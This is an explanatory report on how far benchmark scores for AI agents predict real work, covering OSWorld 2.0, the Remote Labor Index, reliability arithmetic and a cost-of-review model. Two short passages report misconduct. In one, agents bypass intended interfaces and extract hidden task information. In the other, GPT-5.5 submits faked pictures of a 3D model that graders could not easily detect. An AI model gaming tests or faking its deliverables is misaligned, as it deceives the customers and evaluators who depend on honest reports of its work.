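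The argument failed within months as a prediction about scores. Steelman Labs cited best results of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2% on the original version of Agents' Last Exam, and the lower of Snorkel AI's two OSWorld 2.0 results for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort was 31.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the product of OpenAI's largest training run, finished about 32% of the workflows in the October test by Wang and colleagues, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5 in June.

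The company was more accurate about tokens. In the November results for Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million output tokens and Astra 5.1 million, but their pass rates differed by less than one percentage point, so output length evidently doesn't explain why some agents do better than others.

Two other claims in the argument are too strong. Steelman Labs writes that agents bypassed the intended method in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden information in about 14%, though these figures cover only improper methods, not every use of code. The office study also contradicts the general claim that working through the interface is cheaper. But that result comes from editing files, and editing a spreadsheet with a script is much easier than working out how a hotel's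 website handles bookings.

None of these scores refutes the claim about moving screens. Only six of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 workflows involve a screen that keeps changing, so an agent that failed all six could still score 94%. Steelman Labs points to WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions, on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do far worse. Forecasts for that kind of work need a trend from a test like WebGames and can't be inferred from OSWorld 2.0.

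### Why agents can pass one test and fail the other

The office tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Many OSWorld 2.0 requests leave out information the agent needs, and it has to notice that something is missing before it can look for it. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam also require specialist knowledge. An agent that is excellent at carrying out instructions can therefore still fail because it doesn't know what the instructions left out.

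All three tests are also easier than much real work because they are graded automatically, which limits them to tasks whose results a script can check. That excludes tasks such as making a persuasive presentation.

The best agents can complete some long tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, in which agents had to follow an organisation's rules as their responsibilities changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed less than 20%. The length of the working day alone evidently doesn't determine the success rate. A forecast of the frontier score may also be far too high for the agent a company can afford.

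### A 98% success rate over 20 subtasks

Suppose a job has 20 subtasks that must all be done correctly, and an agent has a 98% chance of completing each one. If the subtasks succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. To finish 98% of such jobs, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per subtask. So an improvement from 98% to 99.9%, which looks negligible on a benchmark chart, can matter more to a user than an earlier rise from 60% to 80%.

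The calculation is wrong when failures are related. With the same average success rate of 98% per subtask, the agent might fail every subtask in 2% of jobs and none in the others, so it would finish 98% of jobs. If instead no job contained more than one failure, 40% of jobs would contain one, and the agent would finish only 60%.

Failures can cluster strongly, as in the office study, where all the points Opus 5.5 lost were on two tasks. It would almost always finish a job made up of 20 tasks like the other 50, but would often fail a job that included following a drawn line. The 67% figure would be a poor forecast for either job. Retrying often doesn't help either. For four of the models tested, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time.

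Long jobs can also lower the success rate of later subtasks, because agents forget what they read earlier. If the rate is 98% for the first ten subtasks and 95% for the last ten, the agent finishes 49% of these 20-subtask jobs. An agent that checks its work and corrects half of its errors raises its rate per subtask from 98% to 99% and finishes 82%.

Some testers now measure this kind of reliability directly. In AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 analysis tasks, Artificial Analysis counts a task as solved only if the agent gets it right on all five attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would score 59% if each attempt were independent, but 90% if it always passed the same tasks and always failed the rest. A forecaster who has both the average and the five-attempt score can tell which case is closer to the agent's actual behavior.

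### Why short jobs remain unautomated

A 2025 Epoch AI essay offers three explanations for why people still write their own emails even though METR measured the best models' time horizon at about an hour.

First, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. If METR had used chess instead of software tasks, a similar analysis would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, even though those computers could do almost no office work.

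The second is that a horizon describes a success rate of 50%, but many jobs need 95% or more. On METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the horizon about a hundredfold, from an hour to less than a minute. The essay warns that the curve is unreliable at such high rates, and later evidence supports the warning. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, Claude Opus 5's 59-minute horizon on OSWorld 2.0 would shrink to about 18 seconds at 99%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, got full marks on 50 office tasks that must take people longer than that. For clear tasks in familiar software, agents are far more reliable than the curve predicts.

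The third explanation is that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. To answer an email about a job, an agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. To follow up on a project, it has to know what people said in an unrecorded meeting. Giving an agent access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation raises privacy and security problems. This explanation has held up best, since unstated information also made many OSWorld 2.0 workflows difficult.

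The essay also shows that knowing these limits doesn't guarantee an accurate benchmark forecast. It predicted that OSWorld scores would pass 85% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 72.6%.

### Evidence from paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a customer would accept an agent's work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

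When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In log-odds, the record on these paid projects rose by 2.0 in about eight months, from a very low level. The best single models on OSWorld gained about 1.2 in the same length of time.

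Better models were only part of the reason. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, describes a new harness in which a second agent plays a demanding client and sends faulty work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

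The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI graders, which ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model itself. A rising score from an AI grader may reflect work that looks better without being more useful. The projects that took people longest were not consistently the hardest for agents, so the method of predicting success from task length doesn't work for these projects.

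Across four tests, Fable 5's success rate falls as the work becomes less like a short exercise. The last row comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, which describes projects built from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files.

| Test | Kind of task | Fully completed by Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop tasks, median about two minutes | 86.0% |
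| OSWorld 2.0 | Linked workflows, median 1.6 hours | 36.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | 16.1% |
| AA-Briefcase | Simulated office projects lasting weeks | 3% |

An agent that rarely completes a whole task may still be useful. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave agents work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one researcher took from his own job. Work that meets only some of the criteria might save a person time if they can quickly correct the rest, but it might not if they have to find the errors first.

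*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests rise. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that agents could replace a whole profession.

Data on what customers buy can't yet show whether benchmark progress carries over to real work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. This is evidence that people are changing how they work, but the study doesn't measure the share of jobs that agents complete. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

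### What a benchmark forecast can be used for

A benchmark forecast is most useful for predicting scores on the same test and for deciding when to reassess agents. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on both OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index, so a sharp rise in OSWorld 2.0 scores is a reason to expect some improvement on the Remote Labor Index. A company could use a forecast of OSWorld 2.0 scores to schedule a trial of agents on its own work. It would then need to measure the success rate in that trial by giving the agents a sample of its recent jobs and having the people who need the results judge them.

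Whether that rate is high enough depends on the cost of checking. Let H be the cost of having a person do the job, c the cost of the agent's attempt, r the cost of reviewing it and p the agent's success rate. If the reviewer catches every failure and a person then redoes the job, using the agent saves money when:

p > (c + r) / H

If a job costs $80 for a person to do, $20 for the agent to attempt and $12 to review (all invented figures), the agent saves money when its success rate is above 40%. At 50%, the average cost is $72 per job.

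Now suppose the agent succeeds 98% of the time, but the reviewer misses half of its failures and each missed failure costs $5,000. The missed failures add an average of $50 per job, bringing the total to about $83. On these figures, this agent costs more than the person it replaces, even though the agent that fails half the time saves money.
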